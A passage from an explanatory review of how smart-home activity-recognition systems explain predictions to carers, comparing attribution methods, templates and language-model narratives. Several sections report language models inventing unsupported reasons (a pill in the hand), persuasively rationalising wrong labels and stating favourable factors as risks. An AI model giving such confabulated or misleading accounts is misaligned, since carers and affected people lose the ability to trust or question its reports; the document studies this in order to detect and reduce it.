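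Its score for medicine-taking was 0.63, far above the near-zero scores that Liu and colleagues later reported for the same home, but the tasks differed. Das and colleagues merged the morning and evening doses into one label, and each of their 3,298 samples covered a single activity, whereas Liu and colleagues' windows often spanned more than one. These differences probably explain much of the gap in scores. Live monitoring in someone's flat is closer to Liu and colleagues' harder task.

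For each prediction, the researchers took the top three reasons from each method and put them into a sentence. They also built LIME+, a variant of LIME that reports how long a sensor mattered. Plain LIME scores each sensor separately for each minute, so it might give one minute of bathroom movement as the reason for predicting "bathing" when the movement had counted over many consecutive minutes.

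The methods gave different reasons for the same prediction. In one cooking episode, SHAP attributed the prediction to movement on the sofa in the TV room, then at the kitchen entrance, then in the kitchen. LIME attributed it to three temperature readings, two of them from a thermostat near the bathroom.

#### What "sensible" meant

In the 2021 preprint, 92.2% of SHAP's explanations were sensible, compared with 87.4% for Anchors and 64.1% for LIME, out of 167 per method.

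To get them, the researchers hand-picked a list of nearby sensors for each activity. An explanation passed if at least one of the sensors in it was on the list for the predicted activity. (The preprint calls such explanations "accurate", but defines this as sensible or credible and says that it doesn't concern whether they capture the classifier's workings.)

This is a lenient test. The list for medicine-taking has eight of the home's 33 sensors, so three different sensors picked at random would include at least one of the eight about 58% of the time. For "work", which has only one sensor on its list, the figure would be 9%. Every sensor on the cooking list is also on the medicine list, so any explanation that passes for cooking would also pass for medicine-taking. Knowing that the explanation was sensible would not help a daughter tell whether her mother took a tablet or made toast.

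The more serious problem is that the test measures plausibility. It compares the explanation with what a person would expect, without checking how the classifier made its prediction. If the LSTM did learn to rely on the thermostats, perhaps because temperature tracks the time of day, then LIME's odd explanation of the cooking episode was the faithful one, and LIME scored lower for giving it.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right 94% of the time on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A test that rejected absurd-looking explanations would have discarded these, even though their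 absurdity showed that the classifier would fail on messages from other sources.

So the 92% doesn't show that SHAP was more faithful than LIME in the Milan home. It may have been. Nobody checked.

#### Waiting for the explanation

On a quad-core desktop computer, LIME took 5.9 seconds to explain one prediction, SHAP 695 seconds and Anchors 739. A wait of eleven or twelve minutes would be acceptable for a clinician's monthly review, but too long when the medicine drawer has opened three times in half an hour. Faster hardware and rougher estimates would shorten the wait, but rougher estimates are less faithful.

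### What people made of the explanations

For the preprint's user study, Das and colleagues recruited 144 people, with an average age of 38, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant played a remote carer for Pat, an older person with dementia. They read what Pat was doing and then saw five statements in random order. Four were explanations, one from each method (counting LIME+). The fifth only repeated the label, such as "The activity is 'bathing'." Participants chose the statement they preferred and rated how strongly they agreed that the system had identified the activity correctly, that they were confident in its tracking, and that it had given adequate justification.

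People preferred an explanation to the bare label in 84.3% of cases, but four of the five options were explanations, so choosing at random would have produced 80%. The bare label received 15.7% of the choices, and each explanation received about 21% on average. With roughly 1,100 choices in all, the difference is probably real, but it is small, particularly given that the label told people only what they had just read. The researchers nonetheless describe the preference as overwhelming.

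The ratings are better evidence that people wanted reasons. People rated all four kinds of explanation as a more adequate justification than the label alone, and they were more confident in the system's tracking after reading SHAP or Anchors explanations than after reading the label alone.

LIME had the opposite effect. After reading LIME or LIME+ explanations, people were less inclined to believe that the system had identified the activity correctly than after reading no explanation. In the preprint's example, the cooking episode with the thermostats, the prediction was right but the explanation made people doubt it. According to the printed lists, that explanation should have failed the test of whether its reasons were sensible, because no thermostat is on the cooking list, and it is unclear how it reached the participants. People liked LIME+'s sentences about as much as SHAP's but doubted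 the predictions more, so what people prefer to read evidently differs from what they find convincing.

Das and colleagues count these doubts as a harmful effect of explanation. In their study, every prediction participants saw was correct, so any doubt was a mistake and any gain in confidence made reliance more appropriate. They used 93 activities for which, by their own test, all four methods had produced sensible explanations.

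In the mother's flat, some predictions could be wrong. If the system says someone is cooking because of the temperature near the bathroom, a carer has good reason to be suspicious, even if the system happens to be right. Whether such suspicion helps overall depends on whether odd reasons appear more often with wrong predictions, which we can't learn from a study that had none. For the same reason, if some of the labels had been false, the added confidence from SHAP could just as easily have been overreliance.

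Unlike the preprint, the 2023 journal version puts the preference for explanations at 83%, and its abstract describes two carer scenarios, one synchronous and one asynchronous, instead of one. SHAP's success rate is 92%, as in the preprint. Machine-learning experts assessed whether the explanations were sensible. Their judgement is an improvement on a list of nearby sensors, but it is still a judgement of plausibility.

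### DeXAR: sensor data as pictures

Many tools for explaining neural networks were made for images, where they mark the parts of a photograph that led to the label "dog" or "cat". *DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) turns sensor data into images so that it can use these tools.

Arrotta's doctoral thesis, *Neuro-Symbolic AI Approaches for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, describes software that first converts raw signals into states with a plain meaning and a start and end time, such as "medicine drawer open". The software then draws a grid with one row for each possible state and one column for each second. A cell is white if the state held during that second and black otherwise. A few extra columns record the activities the system has recently recognised.

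A 16-second picture of the mother's morning, starting at 08:02:36, would have a white line across the whole kitchen row. The drawer row would have a white dash eight cells long, from 08:02:41 to 08:02:49. Unlike a count of sensor events, the picture shows that the drawer was opened while she was in the kitchen and how long it stayed open. Every cell also has a name that can be used in a sentence.

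Arrotta and colleagues compared three ways of marking the cells that mattered. The first was LIME. The second, Grad-CAM, uses the network's internals to measure how strongly the score for the predicted activity responds to each pattern the network detected in the picture. The third builds the explanation into the classifier using learned prototypes.

A prototype is a typical picture. During training the network compresses each picture into a short code and learns a set of representative codes, 500 for one dataset and 100 for another. To classify a new picture it compresses that one too, measures its distance from every prototype, and bases the label on those distances. The explanation comes from the nearest few. The software expands them back into pictures and lays them over the new one. The score of each white cell is

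*h* = (number of nearest prototypes in which that cell is also white) / *m*

where *m* is the number of nearest prototypes, six in the dataset with 16-second pictures. If all six show someone in the kitchen and five show the drawer open at the same seconds, the kitchen scores 1 and the drawer 0.83. A television that was on in only one of the six scores 0.17. With the threshold at 0.6, the kitchen and the drawer go into the sentence and the television stays out.

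This method looks more faithful than those that treat the network as a closed box, because the classifier works by comparing pictures with prototypes. It is still an approximation. The classifier measures distance between compressed codes and uses all the prototypes, while the explanation counts matching cells in the nearest ones. Only white cells can add to the score, so the absence of an event never appears as a reason, even if it was decisive.

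Arrotta also found a fault in the explanations for the Milan recordings. States that lasted a long time regardless of what the resident was doing, such as a drawer left open, appeared in many prototypes and were then given as reasons in many explanations. This would matter a great deal in the mother's kitchen. If she forgot to close the medicine drawer, the system might give the open drawer as a reason for predicting that she was watching television.

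#### Different reasons for the same prediction

In one of Arrotta's examples, the prediction is that Bob is eating. The prototype-based explanation is that he has been in the dining room, sitting on a chair at the table. The Grad-CAM explanation is that he has been in the dining room and has just cooked a hot meal, and the LIME explanation is only that he has just cooked. Grad-CAM and LIME were applied to the same network, but the prototype method needs its own. Each explanation sounds reasonable, and someone who saw only one would not know that another method gave a different answer.

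Arrotta and colleagues tested the methods on the Milan recordings and on MARBLE, a dataset they had collected from 12 volunteers in a home fitted with sensors. Activities in MARBLE lasted 50 seconds on average. The classifiers reached F1 scores of about 0.9 on MARBLE and 0.8 on Milan. MARBLE's home had a sensor on the medicine drawer, which Milan's did not, but many of the system's reports of medicine-taking were still false. Arrotta attributes this to people taking medicine in several parts of the home and making similar movements during other kitchen activities, such as going to the fridge for water. A drawer sensor may therefore help less than hoped. Activities that the system recognised poorly also tended to get poor explanations with every method.

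In surveys of 84 people for MARBLE and 63 for Milan, participants rated the sentences from 1 to 5. They liked those from prototypes best and those from Grad-CAM least. Most participants were under 31. They too saw only correct predictions, and the classifier was highly confident in all of them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) has since used DeXAR with prototypes as a baseline for explanations by language models. Fiori, Mor and colleagues replaced the pictures with graphs in *GNN-XAR* (2025) and reported better explanations than earlier methods on two public datasets.

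#### Good reasons for wrong predictions

Explaining each short window of sensor data separately, such as every sixteen seconds, is repetitive. If someone spends an hour and a half making lasagne and the system makes a prediction every 30 seconds, it will explain 180 times that they are cooking. In *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers* (2022), Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues joined consecutive windows with the same label and produced one explanation for the whole activity.

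They also scored explanations of wrong predictions, which the user studies had left out. The score measures agreement with common sense. It compares the reasons with a list of which states help to explain which activities, gives credit for those that fit and subtracts those that don't, and runs from 0 to 1. On MARBLE the averages were:

| Method | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
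| Prototypes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Prototypes did best, and the 121 people who rated these explanations agreed. But the reasons from prototypes were almost as sensible when the system was wrong as when it was right, so a daughter reading them would have had very little reason to be suspicious. LIME's explanations were worse on average, but their quality fell much further when the prediction was wrong, so they might have served her better as a warning. Results might differ on other data, since Arrotta found that prototypes scored much lower on wrong predictions in the Milan recordings.

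Arrotta suggests making prototypes more informative by mentioning what they contain that the new picture lacks. Suppose Alice is reading a book at her desk and the system reports that she is working. The nearest prototype shows the computer on, so the explanation could add that the computer is off, although this activity usually involves using it. The surveys did not test sentences like this. If the mother's fridge also had a sensor, her explanation might read: "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02, but nobody went to the fridge for water afterwards, as usually happens." That would have given the daughter a reason to ring on the morning the home help came for a plaster.

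## Turning reasons into sentences: templates and language models

Once the attribution method has run, the software has a label and a short list of the events that contributed most to it. Designers have three ways to give the daughter an explanation she can read. They can fill in a template, which is a fixed sentence pattern with gaps for sensor names, values and times. They can have a language model reword the computed reasons. Or they can give a language model the sensor data itself and have it produce both the label and the explanation.

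For the mother's 16-second window, the attribution method selected someone's presence in the kitchen and the open medicine drawer as reasons, and left out the television.

| Route | What goes in | What might come out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template | The label "taking medicine" and the two reasons, with times | "I predicted taking medicine because the medicine drawer was open for eight seconds while someone was in the kitchen." |
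| Language model rewords the reasons | The same label and reasons, plus instructions on wording | "I predicted taking medicine because she was in the kitchen and briefly opened the medicine drawer, which suggests she was getting her tablets." |
| Language model predicts and explains | All three states, a description of the home and a list of possible activities | "I predicted taking medicine mainly because she went to the medicine drawer in the kitchen." |

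The outputs are invented but follow the style of real ones. The second sentence probably reads best, but no sensor data supports its last clause. If the home help opened the drawer to look for a plaster, only the template's reasons would still be true.

### Filling a template

A template needs rules for what goes into its gaps. Pourghasem's master's thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (2025), sets such rules for a classifier that recognises walking, sitting and similar activities from smartphone sensors. A clustering algorithm sorts the attribution scores into strong, moderate and negligible. The version for non-experts lists at most three inputs, with up to three moments for each, and marks every one as a positive or negative influence. A second template, used when nothing stood out, states that the decision did not rest on any particular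 part of the data.

Templates have the advantage of adding nothing to the attribution. A designer can check every pattern in advance, and if the attribution is faithful, the sentence will be too. However, templates take manual work. Michele Fiori and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, point out that every new device or activity needs new rules, and that the results are rigid. The explanations can also be uninformative. One template explanation in their study reported that a person had been in the dining room "for less than a minute", but the time window it described was only 16 seconds long.

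People tend to prefer language models' sentences. Pourghasem showed 12 participants a template explanation and one written by Llama 3 70B, an open-weight language model, for each of 12 predictions. Participants preferred the language model's explanations in 78% of responses. The nine non-experts also rated these as more faithful, even though the templates copied the attributions exactly and so could not have been less faithful. Pourghasem found this surprising and suspected that the clearer text had made a better impression overall. The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection.

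### Two systems for the home

Fiori and colleagues built a system for each of the two language-model routes. Both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

LLMExplainer rewords reasons computed by another system, in this case DeXAR with prototypes. It receives the predicted activity, the start and end of the window, and the important states with their times. Its instructions are to write an explanation that non-experts can follow, without sensor types or exact timestamps, beginning "I predicted the activity" and continuing with "because the subject". The model may reason about how the states relate to one another, but must not "add inferences that are not directly supported by data".

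LLMe2e ("e2e" stands for "end to end") uses GPT-4o without DeXAR. Its instructions list the rooms, the household items with sensors and the possible activities. For each window, the model receives every state the sensors detected, relevant or not. It must reason step by step, choose the most likely activity and write a short explanation containing only the most important information. LLMe2e needs no training data from the home because it relies on what GPT-4o has already learned about how people live.

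The researchers compared LLMe2e's predictions with those of DeXAR, which had learned from 70% of each dataset, on the remaining 30%. One dataset was MARBLE. The other, UCI ADL, covers two real homes with one resident each, for 14 days in Home A and 21 days in Home B. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | DeXAR | LLMe2e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MARBLE, weighted average | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| MARBLE, taking medicines | 0.43 | 0.29 |
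| MARBLE, setting the table | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| UCI ADL Home A, weighted average | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| UCI ADL Home B, weighted average | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The averages are impressive for a system that had seen no examples from these homes. In Home A it recognised some snacking (0.40), while DeXAR recognised none because its training data contained too few examples of it. The system did badly on activities that can't be told apart using general knowledge, such as setting a table and preparing a meal. Both systems were poor at recognising medicine-taking, the activity the daughter cares about.

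LLMe2e also depends on sensors that register what people touch and use. Fiori and colleagues left out homes that rely mostly on motion sensors, because movement in a room is weak evidence of what someone is doing there. In their example from the Milan home, the resident was working during a six-minute window. GPT-4o listed eleven observations from that window, including movement near the desk, but labeled it "kitchen activity".

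### What 247 people thought of the explanations

Fiori and colleagues recruited 366 people for the surveys through Mechanical Turk and excluded about a third using attention checks. Of the 247 who remained, 123 rated explanations for MARBLE and 124 for Home B. For each activity, they saw one prediction with three explanations, from DeXAR's template, LLMExplainer and LLMe2e, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5. In both surveys, LLMExplainer was rated highest, LLMe2e slightly lower, and the template lowest. The paper shows the ratings as box plots without giving averages, so the differences are hard to quantify.

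LLMExplainer and DeXAR used the same reasons, so people were responding to the wording. For a window in which someone was eating, DeXAR's template used 43 words to report hand gestures, a dining chair and the dining room. LLMExplainer's explanation was nearly 80 words long. It added that the hands were probably handling food, that dining rooms are a common place for meals, and that all this "strongly" indicated eating. Length can't be the only reason people liked LLMExplainer's explanations, though, because they liked LLMe2e's nearly as much, and LLMe2e used only 27 words.

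The surveys can't show whether the explanations would help anyone in the daughter's position. Every prediction in them was correct, so a persuasive explanation could not lead anyone to trust a wrong one. Only about 4% of respondents were over 50, and 98% had a university degree. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, and nobody appears to have repeated the surveys with a newer one.

### Television reported as medicine

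Fiori and colleagues also examined some wrong predictions themselves, and describe three:

| What the person was doing | DeXAR's label and reasons | What LLMExplainer added | LLMe2e's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching television | Taking medicines: hand gestures, in the dining room | The hands were probably holding a pill or a medicine bottle, and people often take medicines in that room | Preparing a cold meal |
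| Eating | Clearing the table: hand gestures, on a dining chair, in the dining room | The person was seated while clearing the table | Eating |
| Preparing a hot meal | Taking medicines: on the couch, television on, in the living room | A television often means a relaxed setting in which someone might take medicines | Watching television |

In the first case, the evidence that someone was taking medicine was hand movement in a dining room. LLMExplainer's explanation suggested they were holding something "such as a medicine bottle or a pill", although there was no such bottle in the data. It ended with the statement that the combination of factors "strongly supports" the prediction.

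In the third case, which shows the effect of the rewording most clearly, the template's explanation was that the person was taking medicines because they were sitting on the couch with the television on. Almost anyone would wonder what the television had to do with it, and that would be a good reason to ring. The clumsy sentence, like LIME's odd reasons, could have served as a warning. LLMExplainer changed the couch to a chair and supplied the missing connection, so the explanation no longer looked odd.

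Fiori and colleagues found that LLMe2e's explanations were shorter and less convincing when the label was wrong, and they suggest that seeing the whole window helps. LLMe2e did get the second case right. But when a model chooses the label to fit the states, its wrong labels will usually come with plausible explanations. "Watching television" is a reasonable label for someone on a couch with the television on, even when it is false, and no wording of the explanation would reveal the error.

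The paper reports that LLMExplainer sometimes went beyond the sensor data, despite an explicit instruction not to. It doesn't report how often this happened, and three chosen examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

### Why a given label produces a case for it

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. When LLMExplainer begins its answer, that text already contains the label "taking medicines" and an instruction to write "because". The most natural continuation is a reason that supports the label, and the required format doesn't allow the reply that the evidence is thin. DeXAR also passes on only the states that the window shares with its prototypes, so evidence for another activity may already be missing.

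Researchers noticed the effect well before GPT-4o. *LIREx* (2020) studied systems that explain whether one sentence follows from another. Giving the text generator the label constrained it very strongly, and it could produce a spurious explanation to match. The problem went away when the researchers withheld the label. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) asked language models to explain wrong answers. Their explanations often reframed the question or presented selected details, and convinced both people and other language models.

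Pourghasem found a clearer case of the same problem, using artificial data in which some predictions had no influential inputs. The prompt gave the model every attribution score and a threshold below which a score should not count, but the model still sometimes named inputs below the threshold as important. On these cases, its explanations averaged 2.6 out of 5 for faithfulness, by the researchers' own ratings. When the software applied the threshold itself and gave the model only the influential inputs, or a statement that there were none, the average rose to 5.

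Language models can also misstate the reasons for decisions about people. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had language models explain why a student must take remedial classes. In a third of cases, the three most important factors had all pushed the prediction towards passing. In those cases, two models from Mistral presented favourable factors as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

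When one model both predicts and explains, it is not given a label to justify, but it may still write its explanation after choosing the label. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) calls explaining before predicting "reasoning" and explaining after predicting "rationalisation". LLMe2e does some of each, since it reasons step by step, gives a label, and then writes the explanation that the daughter would see. The earlier reasoning may shape that explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches how the model reached the label. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that producing an explanation is just another run of the model, and that the result is text that resembles a justification.

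*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that asking for an explanation may also change the prediction. The home tests provide a hint of this. ADL-LLM, an earlier system that labels activities without explaining them, was tested on a larger share of MARBLE. It matched LLMe2e's average of 0.80 but scored 0.47 for medicine-taking, against LLMe2e's 0.31. The two systems also described the sensor data differently, so the explanations may not have caused the gap in medicine-taking scores.

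Better instructions help somewhat. With real smartphone data, Pourghasem's model mistook attribution scores for sensor readings and inferred movements from them. It stopped when instructed to mention only importance and never what had happened in the signal. Fiori and colleagues suggest giving LLMExplainer the full window, filtering out moments when people switch activities, and having a second model check each reason against the data. *From Plausible to Actionable* also recommends a verification step for any system that puts attributions into words.

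### Checking the text against the attribution

Early systems did most of their checking after the text was written. XAIstories, by David Martens and colleagues, used language models to turn SHAP values into short narratives, which both lay users and experts preferred to the raw values. Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues, used a Narrator to write the text and a Grader, a language model, to score it.

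He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, check the narrative as part of the writing process. For each reason in a narrative, a language model extracts its rank (its importance according to the text), its sign (whether it counted for or against the prediction) and its value. Ordinary code then compares these with the correct answers in the attribution.

In the example of the mother's morning, SHAP gave the drawer 0.50 and the kitchen movement 0.20. Suppose the narrative reads: "The main reason was movement in the kitchen. The medicine drawer, which was open for ten seconds, also pointed to medicine-taking."

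| Reason | Rank in the text | Sign in the text | Value in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen movement | First (should be second) | For (correct) | Not stated |
| Medicine drawer | Second (should be first) | For (correct) | 10 seconds (should be 8) |

The accuracy for each column is

accuracy = Σ *c* / (*M* × *n*)

where *M* is the number of narratives, *n* is the number of reasons in each, and *c* is 1 for a correct entry and 0 for a wrong one. Here the rank accuracy is 0, because one swap puts two reasons out of place, and the sign accuracy is 1. Value accuracy depends on how one treats the missing entry. He and Martens count it as correct, which gives 0.5. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave missing entries out of the calculation, which gives 0. Under the first rule, a narrative can avoid every value error by being vague.

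#### How many errors there were, and how many went away

He and Martens had DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, explain 100 predictions about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke, none of them from home sensors. The model wrote a narrative for each prediction, covering the four most important reasons, and 31 of the narratives contained at least one error. That probably overstates the usual rate, since the researchers ran the model four times and kept the worst set to leave room for improvement. Most of the errors were in rank, where accuracy was 90%, compared with 96% for sign and 99% for value.

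To repair the faulty narratives, a second model used a list of each narrative's errors to rewrite it, and the check ran again. The best results came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with very simple feedback, which named the reason and the kind of error but not the correction. The number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 and then to 3. The count starts at 30 because the extraction step doesn't always produce the same result from the same text. More explicit feedback left 8 or 9, although some of those were mistakes by the checker, often caused by vague wording. For example, if one factor "slightly" improved the odds and another gave a "minor" boost, it is unclear which mattered more. Using a majority vote of five different models for the extraction improved the results for four of the five models tested as writers.

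Polishing the prose undid much of the earlier correction. When He and Martens added a component that checked only for awkward transitions and weak logic, 28 narratives were still faulty in one version and 25 in another. Its suggestions included grouping similar factors, which scrambled their order, and reversing a factor's influence to fit common sense. Such reversals also occurred without the component. In one case, the classifier had counted a lack of family support in a student's favour, but the narrative presented it as counting against the student.

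A home system that used this check would catch swapped reasons and wrong durations, but it would probably miss the pill bottle. An explanation could give the hand movements the right rank, sign and duration, and then add that the person was probably holding a pill. No entry in the attribution would contradict that addition, so the text would pass as completely faithful. To catch it, a checker would have to look for claims that no sensor event supports, which is closer to what Fiori and colleagues propose.

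The check also assumes that the attribution and the data behind it are sound. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) corrupted the inputs of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, then had language models narrate the attributions. The narratives described misleading attributions as though they made sense. Language models acting as readers recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they saw only the data and the scores, while those that also saw a narrative recognised 15%. The drop may be larger or smaller in people. A stuck drawer sensor could cause the same problem in the mother's flat.

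### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

If language models replace unusual facts with more typical ones, people whose circumstances are unusual may get worse explanations. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with five language models and 400 unfavorable decisions in lending, employment and education. The models wrote each narrative with characteristics the classifier had not used, such as sex, age, race or health, in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped.

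Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the direction of a factor's influence correctly 99% of the time, GPT-4.1 94%, Ministral 14B 76% and GPT-4o mini 71%. In 86% of the errors, the model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods".

These errors did not depend on who the person was, but they were more common for some groups than others. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini got this backwards in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the model gave the correct direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex would not fix this, because the error comes from the years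 of experience.

Other differences did come from the characteristics themselves. When the prompt included race, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's narratives for non-white law school applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The narratives had a word limit, so this statement left less room for other content. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the less important factors when the prompt included race, and 28% when it did not. GPT-4.1 wrote in a slightly less positive tone about boys than about girls, and the difference disappeared when the prompt left out their sex.

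The finding on health is probably the most relevant to care. GPT-4o mini mentioned a student's health in 28% of narratives when it was poor and 2% when it was good. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used it. A home system might well include a resident's dementia diagnosis in the prompt so that the language model can adjust its wording. These results suggest a risk that the diagnosis would then appear as a reason for an alert based only on a drawer sensor.

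Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the characteristics were withheld. Van den Bulck and colleagues caution that their samples could have missed smaller differences. Withholding the characteristics did not correct a weak model's errors either. Without them, GPT-4o mini more often replaced employees' real details with more typical ones.

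### Keeping the data in the home

The more accurate language models mostly run on remote servers. *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) objects to activity recognition that relies entirely on a language model outside the home, and Fiori and colleagues raise the same concern about privacy. They also calculated that explaining overlapping 16-second windows around the clock with GPT-4o would have cost about $230 a day. Prices change, and a system could reduce the cost by explaining only the windows that lead to a message, but private information, such as when a resident opens her medicine drawer, would still leave the home.

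A small model in the home avoids this, but it would make more errors if the results on lending and employment carry over. One remedy is to give the model less to work out. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent*, used a model with only half a billion parameters to describe how one person's routine changed over several days. Their software first computed the main facts, such as which area of the home the person used most and whether activity was rising or close to normal, and put them into the prompt in a fixed structure. With five-day windows, the share of cases in which the model named the right pattern rose from 27% to 82%. The test was tiny, with a net gain of six windows, and it scored only the name of the pattern, such as "increasing trend", not the accuracy of the accompanying sentences.

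## How much to say: completeness against comprehensibility

An explanation of the mother's morning could mention only the medicine drawer, or it could list every event in the window that affected the prediction. The second is more complete, but few daughters would finish reading it. Completeness is how much of what drove the prediction the explanation reports, and comprehensibility is how easily the intended reader can understand and correctly restate it. Beyond some point, increasing one reduces the other. Experiments on where that point lies have had some surprising results, though nearly all of the experiments took place outside the home.

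### Completeness and soundness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish completeness from soundness. Soundness is the extent to which each thing an explanation reports is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth").

If the classifier relied on both the medicine drawer opening and motion in the kitchen, the explanation "because the medicine drawer opened" is sound but incomplete. A sound explanation can still mislead through what it leaves out. Adding "and she was holding a pill" makes the explanation longer and less sound, because no sensor detects pills.

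Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, instead define completeness as how accurately a description captures a model's behaviour, which combines the two ideas. Kulesza and colleagues' definition covers how a system works in general, but a daughter reading an alert mostly needs the reasons for one prediction.

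### Putting a number on completeness

For one prediction, feature attributions provide a simple measure. Write φ(*i*) for the attribution of input *i*, which could be its Shapley value, and *R* for the set of inputs the explanation mentions. Then

completeness = Σ |φ(*i*)| over the inputs in *R* ÷ Σ |φ(*i*)| over all inputs

Suppose the window for the mother's morning starts a little earlier than before and takes in more sensors. The classifier starts from a probability of 0.10 for "taking medicine", and six inputs move it to 0.68:

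| Input | Attribution | Completeness if the explanation stops here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine drawer opened at 8:02 | +0.40 | 43% |
| Movement in the kitchen | +0.20 | 65% |
| Front door opened at 7:58 | −0.15 | 82% |
| Time of day | +0.10 | 92% |
| Bed empty | +0.05 | 98% |
| Television on | −0.02 | 100% |

The absolute values of the attributions add up to 0.92. The three largest add up to 0.75, so an explanation that includes them is 82% complete. Including the other three would double the number of reasons but raise completeness by only 18 percentage points.

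But a sentence with "because" tends to list only the reasons in favour. The three largest supporting reasons are the drawer, the kitchen and the time of day, which add up to 0.70, or 76%. That is only six points lower, but the explanation now leaves out the front door, the main evidence against the prediction. If this was the morning the home help came for a plaster, only the front door evidence could have shown the daughter that someone else was there.

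(The measure has to ignore the signs. If positive and negative attributions cancelled out, the total would be 0.58 and the three supporting reasons would be 121% complete.)

An explanation that lists all six inputs but wrongly presents the front door as a reason for the prediction still scores 100% for completeness, so soundness needs a separate check. The score also depends on how finely the software divides the data. If a classifier receives one value per sensor per minute, thirty minutes of movement in one room might count as thirty inputs with equal attributions. An explanation that mentions three of them would then cover a tenth of the total. "She was moving about the kitchen for half an hour" covers all thirty and is easier to read, so grouping inputs can improve both completeness and comprehensibility.

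A designer could also require the explanation to include the largest reason against the prediction whenever it makes up at least, say, a tenth of the total. In this example, the front door would qualify, at 16%, but the television would not.

### Testing the trade-off with a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues studied 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. The study's song recommender searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for people with similar tastes, picked artists those people liked, and then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, which sort songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper, and after each one told a researcher why they thought the system had picked it.

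The four groups received different explanations:

| Soundness | Completeness | Account of how the system chose songs | What else it included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The real method, with a sample of the 100 trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, an overview of the whole process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's confidence |
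| High | Low | The real method, with a sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A tree with a single feature | 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, an overview of the whole process |

The researchers scored understanding from 0 to 10, based on each person's correct statements minus their incorrect ones. People given the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to do best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people.

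Completeness appeared to matter more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups more often correctly mentioned features that the system used (5.5 times per person against 4.3 in the other groups) and made fewer mistakes about features (4.6 against 6.3). However, people who received the accurate account of the 100 trees expressed about twice as much uncertainty and need for more information, and they looked at the overview about half as often as people with the one-feature account.

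Oversimplifying had drawbacks too. The one-feature explanations received the three lowest trust scores in the study. One participant, who was repeatedly told about loudness, couldn't see "why it keeps going back to that". The participant was right to be suspicious, because the system used many features. But people could not tell whether an explanation was inaccurate or incomplete. They rated accuracy and completeness separately on 21-point scales, and the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average.

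A home system that always gives the drawer opening as its only reason could lose the daughter's trust in the same way, because she would eventually notice a morning when the drawer opened and the system reported something else.

The study was small, with four or five people per group. Sessions lasted up to two hours, and participants were there to learn how the system worked, unlike people who receive an alert in the middle of their day. The stakes were also lower than in home or health monitoring, because a bad song recommendation does no harm. The study gives a reason to doubt that the shortest explanation is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't establish how long an alert should be.

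One of its findings probably does carry over. Every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a complete list of its inputs. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the system used the lyrics. A daughter could similarly assume a home monitoring system detects tablets, and a list of sensors in the welcome pack may not correct her.

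### Moderate detail and trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations with three levels of detail on 103 learners in an online course. The learners graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient markers. Each learner then received a final grade with a short, medium or long explanation. The short one was a single sentence stating that the grade came from their peers. The medium one added that the algorithm had adjusted for the markers' bias and accuracy, and named the statistical procedure. The long one also showed the individual grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

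Learners rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

| Explanation | Grade lower than the learner expected | Grade about as expected |
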